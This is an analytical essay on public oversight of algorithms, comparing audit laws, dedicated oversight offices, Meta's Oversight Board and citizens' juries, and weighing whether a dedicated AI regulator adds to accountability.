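In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare algorithm audits with audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They distinguish auditors hired by the company they audit from outsiders who act for the public or the people affected. They argue that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable, and that outsiders need at least four kinds of support.

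Oversight bodies need access to companies' data. A researcher can test a public website without the company's help, but she needs the employer's applicant records to test a hiring tool. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working under Local Law 144 for *Auditing Work* and found that even auditors hired by companies struggled to get the data.

Auditors need accreditation, so that a company can't hire whichever one promises the most favorable report. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent but creates no body to license them or check their work.

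Outsiders whom a company did not invite also need protection. Companies have used their terms of service and threats of lawsuits against researchers. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on its political advertising, saying they were violating users' privacy.

Someone has to act on what an auditor finds. Under Local Law 144, New York City can fine an employer for failing to publish an audit, but the law itself sets no penalty for terrible results.

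Outside auditors with no legal powers can sometimes get companies to change a product by publishing their findings. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for software from three companies that guessed people's sex from photographs, and showed that it did much worse on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' software again. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. This is good evidence that publicity can work, but the case was a favourable one, because anyone could send photographs to the software and the companies were selling to customers who could read the results.

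The evidence on who should pay auditors is better than the evidence on most questions in this field, because researchers ran an experiment with factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random group of plants. Their auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool, other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and accurate auditors later earned a bonus. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

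Smoke is easier to measure again than fairness, so the result may not fully apply to algorithms. Still, New York let companies pick and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that had failed in Gujarat. Private auditors can supply labour and expertise that a city lacks, but a public body would still have to assign them, check a sample of their work and act on the results.

The Council may soon rely on private checks again. In October 2026 its Speaker, Julie Menin, presented ten AI bills. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), the lead bill would stop businesses from selling or deploying an AI system in the city without third-party validation. Without rules on who chooses the validator, the bill could repeat the weakness of Local Law 144 on a much larger scale.

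### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

In November 2025 the New York City Council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. One creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, gather the public's views and take "corrective action". Another requires the office to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public. The third requires it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

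In a statement published by the New York City Council, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored two of the bills, contrasted these "enforceable standards" with OTI's voluntary guidance. The statement describes the office as independent and responsible for investigating public complaints. If the office works this way, it will have most of what the earlier bodies lacked: a basis in law that a mayor can't cancel by order, a duty to examine particular systems, and some way to get them fixed.

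The office's independence is less certain. Under the original 2024 bill, the city's technology commissioner would have set up the office, the mayor would have appointed its director, and the office would have analysed the data and tools that agencies gave it. The Council amended the bill before passing it. Still, an office that depends on the technology department would have to judge that department's own products, such as the MyCity chatbot.

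Route Fifty quotes two people who raised concerns about the bills. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told the Council that the bills did not specify the standards or the audit criteria. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer for the city, asked whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies' needs and flexible enough to allow testing of low-risk tools.

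The law is in force and the office has money, but there is little sign that it has begun work. The city had to create the office by June 2026. McDonough reported in July that the budget included $1.4 million for six employees, and that City Hall would not describe its progress in detail. City & State reported in late August that City Hall said the office was "moving ahead", with no further announcement of its work or plans.

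If the city hired six people, they could do a useful amount of work. Suppose a full review takes 200 hours and each person works 1,600 hours a year. If they did nothing else, they could fully review 48 of the 86 tools on the city's list in a year. They will also have to write standards, answer complaints and look for tools that agencies haven't reported, so 20 reviews a year seems more realistic. This would be a slow start, but an improvement on the task force, which reviewed no tools.

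A separate proposal would help people harmed by companies' software. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the consumer department. The office would warn consumers, recommend enforcement, and run a complaints website covering uses such as hiring, housing and credit, but it could not impose penalties. The bill had seven sponsors when the Council sent it to committee, according to Hoodline. Chen's account of the Council's AI plans in October does not mention this office or the one for city agencies.

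Won's office might have raised the number of complaints from two to 200 by giving people an obvious place to send them. It would not have helped the department much with the 17 cases that the state auditors found, because the auditors found them by looking at companies rather than waiting for applicants to complain.

### The Dutch algorithm unit and register

After the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch government set up a department within the existing data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The department started in January 2023 with a first-year budget of €1 million, due to rise to €3.6 million by 2026. It looks for risks that cross sectors, helps other regulators agree on how to interpret the rules, and publishes a regular report on AI and algorithms. It got no new power to ban or fine, so it depends on the data protection authority's existing powers under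 privacy law and on other regulators' powers in their own fields.

The authority's most visible products are therefore warnings. Before the October 2025 election, for example, it tested several chatbots as sources of voting advice. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the imaginary voter's views. The authority told people not to use chatbots for voting advice. The finding was useful to voters but did not oblige any company to change its chatbot.

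The authority has also helped to correct a system that affected students. From 2012 the Dutch student finance agency used a points system to choose which students to investigate for fraud in grants for living away from home. A student got more points for being young, taking a vocational course or living close to her parents. As a result, the agency investigated students with a migrant background much more often. Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, and in November 2024 the authority concluded that the method was discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

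It is unclear how much credit the algorithm unit deserves for this. Journalists found the fault, the authority reached its legal conclusion using privacy powers it already had, and the agency had stopped using the points system before the authority ruled. But the case does show an advantage of placing the unit inside the privacy authority. The points system was rules-based, so a body limited to AI might have had no power over it.

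The national algorithm register opened in December 2022 and accepts rules-based systems as well as AI. But agencies had no general legal duty to use it, and many didn't. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the government's general auditor, asked 70 public organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. Only 5% were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

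Some of those 433 were experiments or internal tools with little effect on the public, so the gap is smaller than the 5% figure suggests. Still, the Court of Audit, which has a legal right to information, found about 20 times as many AI systems in one survey as the same organisations had voluntarily registered. In 2022 it had already examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed its basic requirements in areas such as privacy, security and control of bias.

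### New South Wales and review before use

New South Wales tries to catch problems earlier. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, in 2021 it became the first Australian state to set up a body to review public sector AI, and this committee, which includes officials and outside experts, examines agencies' proposals for bespoke systems before deployment. Under the state's 2022 assurance framework, an agency first assessed its own project, then sent it to the committee if it cost more than A$5 million or if serious risks remained. The committee gives advice, but the agency remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead.

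Advice is easier to follow when it comes early, because changing a design on paper might take a week, whereas undoing Robodebt took years. A committee that sees many projects can also warn one agency about a mistake that another has just made.

But outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. If an agency drops a bad idea on the committee's advice, there is no harm for the public to notice, and if it ignores the advice, the public may not find out. Agencies also assess their own projects first, so an agency that underrates a project's risks can avoid review unless the project is expensive. And a committee for bespoke AI will miss many ready-made products and rules-based programs.

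The best-documented correction of an automated system in New South Wales came through the state's Ombudsman rather than an AI committee. Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines, had used software to take money directly from people's bank accounts, sometimes emptying them. People left with nothing for food or rent complained to the Ombudsman. In *The new machinery of government* (2021), the Ombudsman published legal advice that the process had been unlawful, because the law gave the power to an official and the software had in effect exercised it. By then Revenue NSW had already begun leaving a minimum balance in each account and had added a human step. The software followed written rules, so an AI committee would probably never have seen it.

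The Ombudsman also commissioned a survey and search, published in 2024, that identified 275 automated systems in use or planned across the state's departments and local councils, including many that most people would not call AI.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's members are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians from around the world. Meta funds the Board through a trust, with $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so the company can't easily cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. The Board published its first decisions in January 2021.

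If Meta's Oversight Board decides that a post should go back up, Meta must restore it unless doing so would break the law. The public bodies in New York, The Hague and Sydney don't have this power in the same form. The Board's wider recommendations aren't binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The Board uses this power often. It issued 53 decisions in 2023 and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. In many of those, Meta admitted its mistake after the Board picked the case. The Board does not choose cases at random, so the 90% figure does not show how often Meta is wrong overall.

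The Board can review only a tiny fraction of Meta's moderation decisions. In 2023, users sent it about 400,000 appeals, roughly 7,500 for each decision it made. Meta has said that it removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Even one million removals a day would add up to 365 million a year, almost seven million for every decision the Board made in 2023. At that volume, the lower error rate would mean 100,000 mistakes a day. The Board has pointed out that machines now make most of these moderation decisions.

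The Board's influence therefore depends on cases that reveal a fault in Meta's moderation system. In its first group of cases, the Board looked at a Brazilian woman's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which an automated system had removed for nudity. The Board recommended better detection of words in images, so that the software would recognise "breast cancer". Meta made the change, and over 30 days in 2023 it sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed by itself. One case thus affected many other posts, although very few compared with the millions removed each day.

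In another case, a human reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images. Software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% succeeded, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta's own appeal figures were enough to reveal a systematic error, but nobody at the company had acted on them. The Board recommended that Meta quickly remove an image from the bank when users keep winning appeals over it.

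The Board can't do the same for ranking, the order in which Facebook and Instagram show people posts. Its cases concern whether a particular item should be up, down or behind a warning screen. It can ask about ranking and make recommendations, and Meta can ask for its opinion on a general policy, but users can't appeal on the grounds that the software showed their posts to nobody. When the Board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked the company how its news feed had affected the visibility of his posts. The company declined to answer. The Board reported the refusal but could not compel a reply.

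So the body with the firmest power over individual decisions has almost no power over the ranking system, which probably matters more. A post that Meta ranks very low may reach as few people as one it deletes.

### Which designs go with results?

| Body | What it can do | Resources | What it has examined | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York task force, 2018–19 | Recommend | Officials and outside experts | No identified city system | A new post, cut in 2022 |
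| New York's hiring-audit law | Fine employers that don't publish audits | The consumer department's existing staff | 32 companies, with one violation found | Few published audits |
| New York's Office of Algorithmic Accountability | Assess tools, set standards, take corrective action | $1.4 million for six posts | Nothing announced by late August 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Dutch algorithm unit | Coordinate and warn; the wider authority can fine | €1 million in 2023, due to reach €3.6 million | Risks across sectors, including chatbots | Hard to separate from the wider authority's work |
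| New South Wales committee | Advise before use | Officials and outside experts | Bespoke AI projects that agencies send | Hard to see from outside |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Bind Meta on single posts; recommend more widely | $280 million through a trust | 53 decisions in 2023 | Restored posts and some changes to software |

The clearest results came from bodies that could get the evidence and had either binding power or an audience the operator cared about. Meta has to obey the Board's decisions on individual posts. The Dutch authority could declare the student points system unlawful, and the companies selling face-analysis software risked losing customers. The bodies that achieved least had people capable of asking good questions, but they depended on operators to tell them which systems existed, and the people who knew the answers could decline to give them.

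A narrow remit also seems to help. The Oversight Board gets a specific post and has to say yes or no, so anyone can see whether it has done its job. The New York task force had to make recommendations for a whole city government and spent months defining its subject. But the Board's narrow remit also keeps it from reviewing ranking, and an office that only settled individual complaints would miss the errors that show up across thousands of cases.

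New or specialised bodies show no clear advantage. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the New South Wales Ombudsman and the New York State Comptroller are general bodies, and each found things that the dedicated arrangement alongside it had missed. They had legal rights to information, experienced investigators and a habit of publishing. The comparison is a little unfair, since the general bodies had decades to build these advantages and most of the dedicated ones are less than six years old.

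Six cases can't support much more than this. They differ in country, subject, age, funding and design, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single feature such as binding powers. The Oversight Board has binding powers, but it also has $280 million and a company that agreed to be bound. "Visible results" is also a biased measure, because it favours bodies that overturn decisions in public over ones that quietly stop a bad project. The New South Wales committee could be the most useful of the six, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

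The evidence is stronger where the records show how a failure happened. We don't need a large sample to understand why a task force with no right to a list of systems didn't produce one, or why a department received only two complaints when it waited for people to complain about software they couldn't see. For the committee, it would help a great deal to have a short published record of how many projects it saw, how many it sent back, and what the agencies changed.

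## Should citizens decide as well as experts?

An office staffed by experts can measure how often a fraud detector accuses honest people. That evidence helps in deciding what rate is acceptable but doesn't settle it, because the answer also depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed fraud. The same is true of deciding whether one group may bear more of the errors than another, and whether to automate the decision at all.

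### Where to set a fraud threshold

In an invented example, 10,000 people claim a benefit, and 200 of them are cheating. Software gives each claim a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold, the agency suspends the payment and investigates.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 150 | 50 | 400 |
| 50 | 180 | 20 | 1,500 |

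Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 50 more frauds and suspends 350 more honest people, or seven for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again to 50 suspends about 37 more honest people for each extra fraud caught. Someone who thinks one missed fraud is as bad as four wrongful suspensions should therefore choose 90. Someone who puts the figure at 20 should choose 70, and someone who puts it at 50 should choose the lowest threshold.

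To settle the matter by comparing costs in dollars, the agency would have to put a value on what a month without income does to an honest family. If the average fraud costs $4,000 and a wrongful suspension is counted only as $200 of wasted staff time, the ratio is 20 and the answer is 70. If the family's hardship counts for another $800, the ratio falls to four and the answer becomes 90. More data would make the $4,000 and the $200 more accurate. A survey could ask people to put a dollar value on the hardship, but claimants and taxpayers would probably give different figures, and someone would have to decide whose to use. Better software would improve every row of the table, but unless it made no mistakes, the agency would still have to choose a row.

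The errors may also fall unevenly. Suppose half of the 400 honest people suspended at the middle threshold are migrants, who make up a tenth of claimants. The agency could set a higher threshold for migrants, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently. Or it could drop the software and investigate 550 claims at random, as many as the middle threshold flags. Random investigation would catch only about 11 frauds, but some people would prefer it because it singles nobody out.

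### How a citizens' jury works

Rahwan's society-in-the-loop leaves such trade-offs to society. One way for society to make them is through a citizens' jury, in which a few dozen people selected by lot study a question, discuss it and recommend an answer. Organisers often call a larger jury a citizens' assembly.

Selecting citizens by lot usually takes two stages. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from a technical university in Lausanne, describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies, 177 of them from people willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted draw then picked 40 of these volunteers, aiming for a balance of age, sex, education and political views.

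The members then hear evidence from expert witnesses, who explain the subject and answer questions. The organisers should include witnesses who disagree with each other. After that, the members work in small groups with facilitators, who try to make sure everyone speaks. The members draft recommendations, comment on each other's drafts and usually vote. The organisers ask them to consider what would be best for the community as well as for themselves.

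Finally, the officials who asked a citizens' jury for advice reply to it. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, notes that juries normally only advise, but that governments often say beforehand how they will respond. South Australia's government, for example, usually commits to presenting a jury's recommendations directly to parliament.

### What juries have concluded about automated decisions

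In *Democratising decisions about technology*, the RSA, a British charity, describes a jury it convened in 2018 with funding from the AI company DeepMind. Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales met for four days between May and October and heard 24 expert witnesses. They had to say under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems.

The jurors wanted independent external audits, a legal duty to explain decisions and a right of appeal. They also wanted software to advise trained professionals rather than replace them. Their views depended heavily on who would use the software. They broadly supported its use in the National Health Service, which they trusted, but many objected to facial recognition because they thought the police would use it in a discriminatory way. An audit of the software alone would not address that objection.

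Two juries in February 2019 considered a narrower question, whether AI should explain its decisions even if this makes them less accurate. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe, 18 people in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry each spent five days on it. They chose between three imaginary systems in four situations:

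| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, nearly all jurors preferred accuracy to an explanation. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came up in. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors thought an explanation could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the system. A law requiring the same explanation in every field would therefore not have suited them.

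The juries sometimes disagreed. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Both groups had seen the same materials and heard the same presentations, so a jury's answer can depend on who is on it. The organisers had also invented the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, which people may not face with real software. The ICO later acknowledged that stressing accuracy without mentioning the systems' limitations may have influenced the jurors. The results still fed into its national guidance on explaining AI decisions, according to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester.

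A recent example comes from Snohomish County, north of Seattle. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) follows 29 randomly selected residents who met for three weekends in spring 2026 and received $500 each. It was published by KNKX, a public radio station whose reporting had helped prompt the project. The residents included a police trainee, a social worker and a software engineer, and some arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether.

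The members passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. They wanted humans to make all final decisions, and staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One member said the board should classify every system by risk and plan how to audit it. A recommendation that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job failed with 79% support, one vote short if all 29 people voted.

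The members also disagreed about how much error to allow. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit finds to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. In July the county council formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Council members had earlier told KNKX that they would consider turning the recommendations into law.

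### Standing bodies with lay members

A citizens' jury disbands after giving its advice, so it can't check whether anyone followed it. Some governments therefore keep a permanent panel of outsiders.

Amsterdam had a participation council for welfare, made up of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. At the end of 2021, city officials showed the council Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which applications for social assistance to investigate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, and thought processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities the city would find.

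The city removed some variables that might discriminate and ran a pilot anyway, from April to August 2023. The algorithm appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the city could not establish whether it discriminated. An outside researcher also advised against it, and the responsible alderman stopped the project in November 2023. City councillors confirmed his decision in April 2024. The participation council had given the right warning 20 months before the alderman acted, but the pilot and the researcher probably influenced the final decision more. Amsterdam has since discontinued the participation council.

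West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, has submitted its data projects to an ethics committee since 2019. The members come from outside the force, but they include lawyers and academics, so they are lay people only in a loose sense. The committee publishes its advice, and the chief constable decides whether to follow it. In 2020 the developers themselves found a coding error in a tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. They had estimated its accuracy at up to 75%, but the corrected figure was below 20%. The committee unanimously rejected their proposal to continue, which gave them a public reason to stop, and the tool never went into operation.

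Some American cities have commissions that review surveillance technology. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, founded in 2016, has nine members appointed by the mayor and city councillors. Before a city department can buy or use such technology, it must give the commission a report on the likely effects and a draft policy for its use. The commission advises the elected council, which then votes. Much of the commission's work is improving these policies, such as rules on how long police may keep records of where people drove.

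In 2019 Oakland's council banned city departments from using facial recognition, as the commission had recommended. But in 2025 the council approved a contract for licence plate cameras that the commission had declined to endorse. San Diego's council had similarly approved licence plate readers and streetlight cameras in 2023 against the advice of its privacy board.

Officials followed the advice in two of these five cases, accepted it late in one and overruled it in two. These are prominent disputes rather than a fair sample, so they don't show how often such bodies succeed. The West Midlands minutes also record the committee's advice better than they record what the force did next. Small changes are probably much more common than cancelled projects.

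### Objections to lay deliberation

The members in Amsterdam identified variables that the developers then removed, although critics doubt that people who have just learned what an algorithm is can help to govern one. Jurors at the RSA asked, as an auditor might, whether postcodes would bias a police risk tool and whether 62% accuracy was good enough.

Snohomish's error limit shows where citizens need help. In the fraud example, the software is wrong on 1.5% of claims at the highest threshold, 4.5% at the middle one and 15.2% at the lowest. Software that flagged nobody would miss all 200 frauds and still be wrong on only 2% of claims, so it would meet either of the limits the members discussed. A statistician could have explained this in a few minutes, and the members could then have set separate limits for false accusations and missed frauds.

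Small groups are harder to make representative. In Switzerland, 44% of the people who answered the survey had been to university, compared with 49% of those available for the assembly. The weighted draw overcorrected, bringing the share down to 37.5%. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a worse case, a jury in Brussels on using AI to ration electricity during shortages. The organisers selected 20 people from 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first session and nine to the last.

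The RSA replies that jurors are there to consider the community's interests, and that nobody claims they are a statistical sample of it. This answer is fair when errors affect the whole community, but weaker when they affect a minority. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers pay them to guess accurately. Most members of a jury that mirrored the population would be likely to make this mistake.

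The RSA recognised the problem and held separate workshops on facial recognition with young people from ethnic minorities, mostly men. One participant said it is easy to accept 70% accuracy "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched". Organisers can also reserve more places for the people a system affects, although the group is then less representative of the public.

Cost is a serious limit. Snohomish paid its members $14,500, on top of the cost of facilitators, rooms and childcare. A county could not do this for every tool it buys, but one recommendation, such as disclosing AI in emails, can cover many tools. Other formats are cheaper. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had 144 people in 18 small groups assess a particular public sector AI tool for its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*.

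Officials can also ignore the advice, as Oakland and San Diego show. Defenders of elected government would say they should be able to, since voters can remove a councillor but not a juror. A reasonable compromise is to make officials promise, before the jury meets, to reply publicly to its recommendations. Snohomish's council did so, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy. If the reply includes reasons, it is at least embarrassing for officials to reject a recommendation arbitrarily.

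Finally, organised groups may capture the process. Selection by lot helps, because lobbyists don't know in advance whom to lobby, and members' careers don't depend on the result. Standing commissions are more exposed, since politicians appoint the members, and the people who apply often already have strong views about surveillance.

The greater danger with juries is that whoever sets the question can limit what jurors discuss. In Brussels, the researchers told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained that this biased the whole process, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped run the jury, accept the criticism. In Snohomish, some members wanted to spend longer on the environmental effects of data centres. They had to write their recommendations on their own time before the facilitators agreed to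 add them as an appendix. An independent panel can reduce the danger. Three outsiders checked the Manchester and Coventry juries' materials for bias, although the ICO's later doubts suggest that they didn't catch everything.

### What to ask a jury, and when

Pop Stefanija and Heyman suggest using juries for real problems that involve a conflict of values, have no clear right answer and are not purely technical. Choosing a fraud threshold fits this description well, as does choosing between explanation and accuracy. Checking whether the software calculates payments correctly does not fit it, and neither does deciding whether a scheme is lawful, since a jury's approval would not have made Robodebt lawful.

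Juries are also far too slow to review individual cases. The Snohomish jury met for about 40 hours. At 20 minutes per case, it could have reviewed only 120 cases in that time, while the middle threshold in the example flags 550 people. Staff and auditors have to review the cases, using the policy the jury recommended.

Many juries meet too early or too late. The one in Brussels met before there was a system to examine. The researchers could not tell jurors what data a system would use, so the jury produced a list of seven principles, such as fairness and transparency, much like the lists experts write. Other juries met too late. Some participants in Nesta's project asked why nobody had consulted them before more than 100 councils tried the tool, and one Snohomish member asked why they were there when reading the list of AI the county already used.

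An agency should therefore ask the jury whether to automate after it has a specific proposal but before it signs a contract. It can ask about the threshold later, when engineers have tested the software on past cases and can fill in a table like the one above with real figures. If elected councillors must then approve the system, as Green proposes, they would have the jury's reasons as well as the agency's.

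The error figures will change after the launch. If the number of honest people suspended rose from 400 to 700, the jury's choice would be based on outdated facts, and someone would have to notice and ask a jury again. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent national assembly in the United Kingdom, which could take such questions as they arise. A small standing panel would be cheaper for a single county or welfare agency. It would receive the error figures every few months and could call a new jury when they change too much.

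## Does a dedicated body add to accountability or dilute it?

When an agency adopts a fraud threshold that a citizens' jury recommended, someone still has to answer for stopping payments to honest people. Supporters of a dedicated oversight body think nobody really does now. Critics think a new body would mainly give ministers, agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) splits Bovens's relation between actor and forum into three phases: information, explanation and consequences. Under this framework, a new body adds to accountability if it strengthens at least one phase without weakening the others. Busuioc's list of possible forums for AI includes existing institutions, such as courts, parliamentary committees and ombudsmen, as well as purpose-built audit and ethics bodies.

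Johnson (2022) points out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* that accountability also depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose residents ask a factory what chemicals it releases into their water, and the company refuses to answer because no law requires it to. Johnson doesn't conclude that the company is unaccountable, because if enough people keep asking, they may create a general belief that it owes them an explanation, and perhaps eventually a law. She thinks accountability for algorithms is at this early stage.

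A dedicated body could speed up the process by asking agencies for explanations regularly enough that they come to expect it. But operators might also learn that they owe explanations only to the regulator. A claimant who asked why her payment had stopped would then get a copy of a certificate instead of an explanation.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom has debated this question for almost ten years. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, called for an independent body to investigate automated decisions. According to ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*, they worried that people could challenge a decision but trade secrecy let the company withhold how its algorithm had reached it. Even in Germany and Austria, which had a reputation for strong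 laws, most of the cases the researchers studied required companies to hand over only general information. A trusted third party could examine the details without passing them to competitors.

Successive UK governments relied on existing regulators rather than a dedicated body. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, concluded that the UK needed no new AI regulator but every existing one had to adapt, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reports. The committee also wanted a stronger central body. It proposed putting the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory unit, on an independent statutory footing, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, but the government never did so.

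Others thought coordination would not be enough. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), an adviser to the Centre's own review of biased algorithms wrote that voluntary guidance, coordination and self-regulation had failed, and called for legislation. A House of Lords committee later proposed a national body for AI in the justice system that would have its own budget and set minimum scientific standards, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. The Conservative government of the time still chose not to create a central regulator, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

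By 2026 at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, and none specialised in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Computer Weekly also describes a 2023 Ada Lovelace Institute analysis that found gaps in oversight, with nobody comprehensively monitoring recruitment and no regulator directly covering some of the work of central government departments.

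Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of the regulators in February 2026 (transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do great good or great harm and which, she said, no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wondered whether electricity was a better comparison, since governments mostly regulate a general-purpose technology through its uses. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) both confirmed that they could not veto a new AI product.

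Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the existing approach. In a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), he listed data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already applied. He told the committee that regulators usually check compliance after a product is released, as they do with other technologies, while the government's AI Security Institute helps developers find risks in powerful models before release.

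### The case for a dedicated body

Narayan's hearing illustrates the argument that too many people share responsibility for any one of them to answer for it. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that another minister was in charge of AI in public services and that each department was responsible for the ethics of its own systems. The Government Digital Service set common standards, but he didn't know what powers it had to enforce them. He had not seen any single analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When a member asked how anyone monitored the legal safeguards on automated decisions, he offered to write to the committee. A dedicated regulator would give Parliament one body responsible for knowing the answers to such questions.

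Critics can reply that this calls for clearer duties, not a new institution. A statute could make the top official in each department answerable for its automated systems, while a fourteenth regulator might only make it harder to tell which regulator is responsible for what. But somebody still needs to question that official, and a parliamentary committee that sees a minister for one afternoon can't examine hundreds of systems.

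Supporters also argue that agencies and vendors have information that outsiders can't get. Busuioc points out that when software advises an official, a reviewer has to understand both how the software reached its output and what the official did with it. The person affected sees neither the software, which the vendor may treat as a trade secret, nor the records of what staff did, which only the agency has.

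Opponents of a new body have a good answer here, because Parliament has already given the ICO more power. William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that recent legislation would allow it to compel witnesses and to require technical reports by third parties, with the provider paying. These powers include much of what the Turing and Oxford researchers wanted. But the ICO's remit covers only the processing of personal data, and software can harm people without using any data about them.

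In Busuioc's example of predictive policing, software wrongly marks a district as high-crime, so the police send more officers, who make more arrests. Those arrests go into the software's training data and seem to confirm the prediction. If two districts have equal crime but one gets 60% of the patrols, that district will produce about 60% of the arrests, and software that assigns patrols by past arrests will send it 60% again.

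Each of those arrests could be lawful, so a court hearing a single case wouldn't notice the fault. Supporters of a dedicated body conclude that individual appeals can't reveal systematic errors. Such appeals are also often hard to bring. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on for work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him. He couldn't have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* adds that even a court ruling against one system can't deal with wider faults in the technology and its use.

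General bodies can also look for patterns, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did. Stephenson said the EHRC already has strong powers to gather evidence of discrimination, including by examining the data behind a system, and that its main problem is capacity. The limits of appeals are therefore a reason to give an organisation the duty to study many cases at once, but it does not have to be a new one.

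Pooling expertise is a better argument for a central body. Ofcom told the committee that it employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, which few regulators could match. If 13 regulators each hired four specialists, none could assign ten people to a difficult system, but one office with all 52 could.

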